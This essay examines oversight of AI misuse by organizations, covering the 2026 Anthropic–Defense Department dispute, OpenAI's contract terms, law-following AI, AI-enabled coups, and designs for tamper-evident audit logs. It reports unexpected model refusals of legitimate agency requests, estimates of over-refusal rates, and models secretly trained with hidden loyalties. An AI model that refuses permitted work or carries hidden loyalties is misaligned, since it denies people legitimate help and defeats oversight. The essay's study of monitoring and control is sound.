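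A pattern or an alert isn't enough to justify a penalty, since a manager can't fairly dismiss somebody without reading what they wrote. An organization could at first show reviewers only an alert's category and severity, and require a second person to agree before they open the chat or learn the user's name. The hospital with 10,000 AI sessions a day would have about ten requests a day to approve, fewer than the searches FBI attorneys now approve.

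## What if the organization itself is misusing the model?

Audit after the fact cannot deter misuse that an organization's own leaders want, because they decide who reads the log and whom to punish. A refusal built into the model doesn't depend on their goodwill, so it matters most in this case. It is also most disputed here, because the organization may be an elected government and the company that built in the refusal is private.

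The Kentucky officer had to type a false reason because his department would have objected to the real one. If a police chief orders officers to track a political opponent, nobody in the department needs to hide the reason. The chief's own auditors review the search log, and an officer who refuses to search risks dismissal. In Becker's formula, the penalty f falls to zero or becomes a reward, so even certain detection deters nobody. Deterrence has to come from outside the department, from a court, a legislature or the press, and they first have to find out about the searches.

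### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 this problem led to an open fight between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Department had used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person.

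In fall 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

The company gave different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a full picture of anybody's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought today's models would make too many mistakes, though he accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical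 for defense. He also accepted that the Department, not companies, makes military decisions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. In January he ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

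Anthropic did not agree. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to defense.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The law that Hegseth cited first defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Department's four-page justification, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

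The court record contradicts much of this. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government eventually backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

Michael had a better argument about pre-approval. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Department could phone them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and the record contains no sign that it stopped one. (An unnamed executive did question the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei then told the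 Department that Anthropic had no objection.)

The Department also worried about refusals that nobody expects. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. A refusal during a battle would be far more dangerous. Testing can find many unexpected refusals, but it can't cover every request that a war might produce. Vendors therefore have a good reason to publish exactly what their models will refuse, so that commanders can plan around it.

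### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged the labels in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the labels, along with Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent to Amodei the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, which said the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She added that the Department was free to choose another vendor.

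On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges also thought it reasonable to fear that the company might design Claude not to perform military functions. This fear concerns future models, so the finding that Anthropic can't alter a deployed one doesn't resolve it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

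The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

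Both lawsuits are about how far the government may go in penalizing a supplier. Neither will settle whether the government may use a model for mass surveillance, and the Department can buy models from companies with different terms.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks the day after Anthropic's deadline. It said the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" of the kind, including Anthropic's. The two agreements differ most in how the developer could enforce its limits.

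| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted use** | A broad list, with two banned uses | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| **Filters** | A monitor that scores requests for risk but cannot block them | OpenAI's own classifiers, which it can update |
| **Where the model runs** | On the Department's systems, through partner companies | In the cloud only, not on devices such as drones |
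| **What the developer sees** | Neither the requests nor the risk scores | Unclear, although OpenAI has staff with security clearances working on the project |
| **Stated response to a violation** | Enforcement of the contract, with no technical means | Ending the contract |

OpenAI has stronger enforcement but a weaker rule. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that forbids a model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department writes the main policy itself, a directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that draws on readers who studied the relevant law, argues that the rules on surveillance and weapons have wide loopholes and that the Department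 can change many of those rules at any time.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. Even if a court agreed, existing loopholes would remain. OpenAI's argument about cloud deployment is stronger. The company says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. But a drone with a reliable data link might not need the model on board.

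The company added a surveillance clause on March 2, two days after publishing the terms. It bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which was Amodei's main example. Because the clause covers only intentional surveillance, the Department might argue that it allows a search for foreigners that also sweeps in many Americans. Intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

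OpenAI writes that it can "independently verify" compliance, but does not say in its announcement who stores the requests and answers, whether its cleared staff may read them, or whom those staff could tell about a violation. An engineer who found evidence of a crime in classified material could not lawfully take it to a newspaper, and would probably have to go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

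Ending the contract would delay the Department but do little to stop it, because other companies could replace OpenAI. In June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Should models refuse illegal orders?

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The agents should refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if those people want them to. The scholars call an agent that would break the law for the people it works for an "AI henchman".

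The threat of prison helps deter human officials from breaking the law. An AI agent can't be imprisoned, so its designers have to build in restraint. The proposal also lets legislatures, rather than the vendor, set the limits. A government that asks for "all lawful uses" has no obvious ground to object to a model that refuses unlawful ones.

The main difficulty is that legality usually depends on facts the model cannot check. Suppose an analyst gives a model 400 names and asks for a summary of their intercepted messages. The request may be legal if all 400 are foreigners abroad and illegal if half are Americans nobody has a reason to search for. The model has only the names and the analyst's word. Human reviewers have the same problem, but they can open the case file or phone a colleague.

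O'Keefe and colleagues can fairly reply that some orders are illegal on almost any facts, such as an order to fabricate evidence against a judge or to shoot peaceful protesters. American military law similarly requires troops to presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A model that followed the same rule would seldom refuse, but even a very low error rate would cause trouble in a large agency. If the model wrongly refused one lawful request in 10,000, an agency that made a million requests a year would have about 100 wrongly refused, and some of those might be urgent.

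For less obvious cases, the model could ask the analyst to state the facts that make the request legal and then proceed. A determined liar could still get through, but the lie would be on record for an investigator to compare with the case file later. Asking would also catch some honest mistakes. Many FBI employees who ran improper searches had misunderstood the legal standard.

A law-following model would not refuse to help with the surveillance that worries Amodei most, because the government can legally buy data on Americans. The developer would also have to decide whose reading of the law the model should follow. If the model defers to the government's lawyers, leaders who want to do something illegal can first get a memo from those lawyers calling it legal. If it relies on its own reading, it overrules officials before any court has ruled against them. The developer could reduce this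 problem by telling the model to follow settled court decisions and to defer to the government's lawyers on points that no court has decided, but many national security programs never reach a court.

### Guarding against a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the most extreme misuse, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a country. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom might refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove that check.

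Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is about 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance is about 6%. People in a real plot influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. A model that refuses to help restores some of the resistance that the other 47 people would have provided.

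Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier: the AI might be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the institution's rules, someone might secretly train it to serve them, or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems. They recommend that developers put rules against assisting coups in the documents that set a model's behavior and in government contracts. They also recommend that independent experts test models for hidden loyalties and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

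The case for refusal is unusually strong when an organization is trying to use the model to take over a country, because the plotters can be punished only if they fail. If they succeed, they control the prosecutors, so the expected penalty shrinks as their chance of success grows. Punishing them later also would not repair the damage.

A single request rarely reveals a coup. A legitimate government might also move troops to the capital, draft an emergency decree or list officials who might resist, even while defending itself against a coup. A model that refused all such requests would be useless in a real emergency. To detect a plot, someone would have to review many requests together, using logs that the plotters don't control.

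Refusal also works only if nobody can remove it. A government with skilled engineers could retrain a downloadable model to stop refusing, although the result might be weaker than the best commercial systems. Buying from several suppliers prevents any one supplier's hidden loyalties from spreading everywhere, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier whose model refuses.

### Should elected governments decide instead?

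The administration's supporters see a vendor's refusal as the threat to democracy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the American people, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. After an April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

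This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and voters can't remove him. A company that may refuse to help with surveillance could use the same power to favor one party or to demand better terms in the middle of a war. Judges have another reason to be wary of letting a vendor decide, which is that the vendor can't see what its model is doing in the field. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

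The argument supports the government's right to decide what it does and to buy from another supplier, a right Amodei and Judge Lin both accept. It gives much less support to punishing the supplier that refused. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If refusing can cost that much, few companies will do it, even when they object to the request.

The position also relies on courts and legislatures to correct the executive, which they can't do if they don't know what it is doing. The FBI's official totals left out searches made through a filter that recorded nothing, so judges and members of Congress who relied on them had incomplete information. Military uses of AI are likely to be at least as secret. Congress could answer Amodei's complaint by passing a law against buying Americans' data without a warrant, and a law-following model could then enforce it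 without the vendor making the rule. Until then, the limit exists only where a vendor insists on it.

### How independent are the auditors?

In the US government, inspectors general do much of this checking by investigating the agencies they belong to. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the Defense Department's. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and he gave neither. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector who investigates something the president wants can therefore lose the job even if a court later finds the dismissal unlawful.

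The offices still do useful work. The inspector general's office at the Justice Department, whose head was not among those dismissed, published its review of the FBI's searches later that year. But the FBI's leaders said they wanted to end the violations it covered. An office like this would have a much harder time with misuse ordered from the top. The overseers of the US Treasury's payment data are better placed, because they include a European Commission appointee whom the president can't dismiss.

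AI companies have a similar problem with their own staff. Researchers at a developer sometimes need versions of a model with few or no refusals, for example to measure how much it could help someone build a weapon. They are authorized users with access that no customer has. The company stores the record of what they do and can dismiss the people who review it. At Anthropic, the reviewers cannot alter the log of who opens customers' chats, but the company's leaders still decide who the reviewers are.

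Internal controls can also fail through neglect, as Anthropic found when its bioweapon filters stayed off for contractors for 11 months. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want security that would hold even against a company's senior executives, and they want outsiders to check how staff use the most powerful models.

Governments are the obvious outsiders to audit companies, and companies can partly check governments through the terms they set. Each has some motive to look for the other's abuses. These checks fail if the two cooperate in the misuse, or if one can punish the other severely enough to make it stop looking, as Hegseth's label nearly did.

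### Splitting control of the log

Nobody should have sole control of a log that might contain evidence against them, so who should hold the log depends on whose misuse it is meant to reveal.

| Who holds the log | Misuse by one employee of the customer | Misuse ordered by the customer's leaders | Misuse by the developer's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Good, since managers know the person's work | Poor | Poor, since the customer can't see inside the developer |
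| Developer | Fair, if it tells the customer | Fair, if its staff may read the log and report what they find | Poor |
| Outside body | Fair, but slower and with less context | Good, if the customer's leaders can't dismiss it | Good, if it also receives the developer's internal logs |

An outside body could check for misuse without reading every classified request. Claude Gov's monitor already gave each request a risk score that Anthropic could not see. The Department could automatically send those scores to a small, security-cleared office that answered to a congressional committee or a court. The office could ask to read the requests behind any cluster of high scores. The executive branch would probably resist sharing operational records with Congress but might accept a court more easily, since the surveillance court already handles classified material.

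Two-person approval suits the few actions that weaken the controls, such as switching off a filter, installing a model with fewer refusals or deleting part of the log. The two people need different bosses, because a second approval adds little if the same leader can dismiss them both. In an emergency, one officer could act alone while the system immediately notified the outside office, much like a hospital's break-the-glass override. That would meet Michael's objection to phoning a vendor, because nobody would have to wait for an answer.

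A tamper-evident record lets people detect changed or removed entries. Software calculates a short fingerprint for each log entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering entry 500 changes its fingerprint, which changes the fingerprint of entry 501 and of every later entry. If the outside office receives the latest fingerprint every hour, an official who rewrites yesterday's entries can't make the new fingerprints match the ones the office already has. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the entries' contents, so sending them is much less sensitive than sending the log.

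Encryption can also prevent any one holder from reading or suppressing the log. The key can be split among five offices so that any three can open the log together. Suppose each office has a 20% chance of being controlled by the people it is meant to check.

- With a single office, the chance that they can block an investigation is 20%.
- If all five shares are necessary, one captured office is enough to block it, and the chance rises to about 67%.
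- If any three shares are enough, they have to capture three offices, and the chance falls to about 6%.

These figures assume that the offices are independent of one another. If one president can quickly dismiss the heads of all five, the chance is close to 20% again, however many shares there are. Some holders therefore must be outside the executive, for example in a court, a legislature or an allied government.

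None of these designs can reveal a request the system never recorded, as happened with the FBI's filter. An organization can also avoid them by running a downloadable model on its own computers, where it alone decides what the model refuses and what to log.
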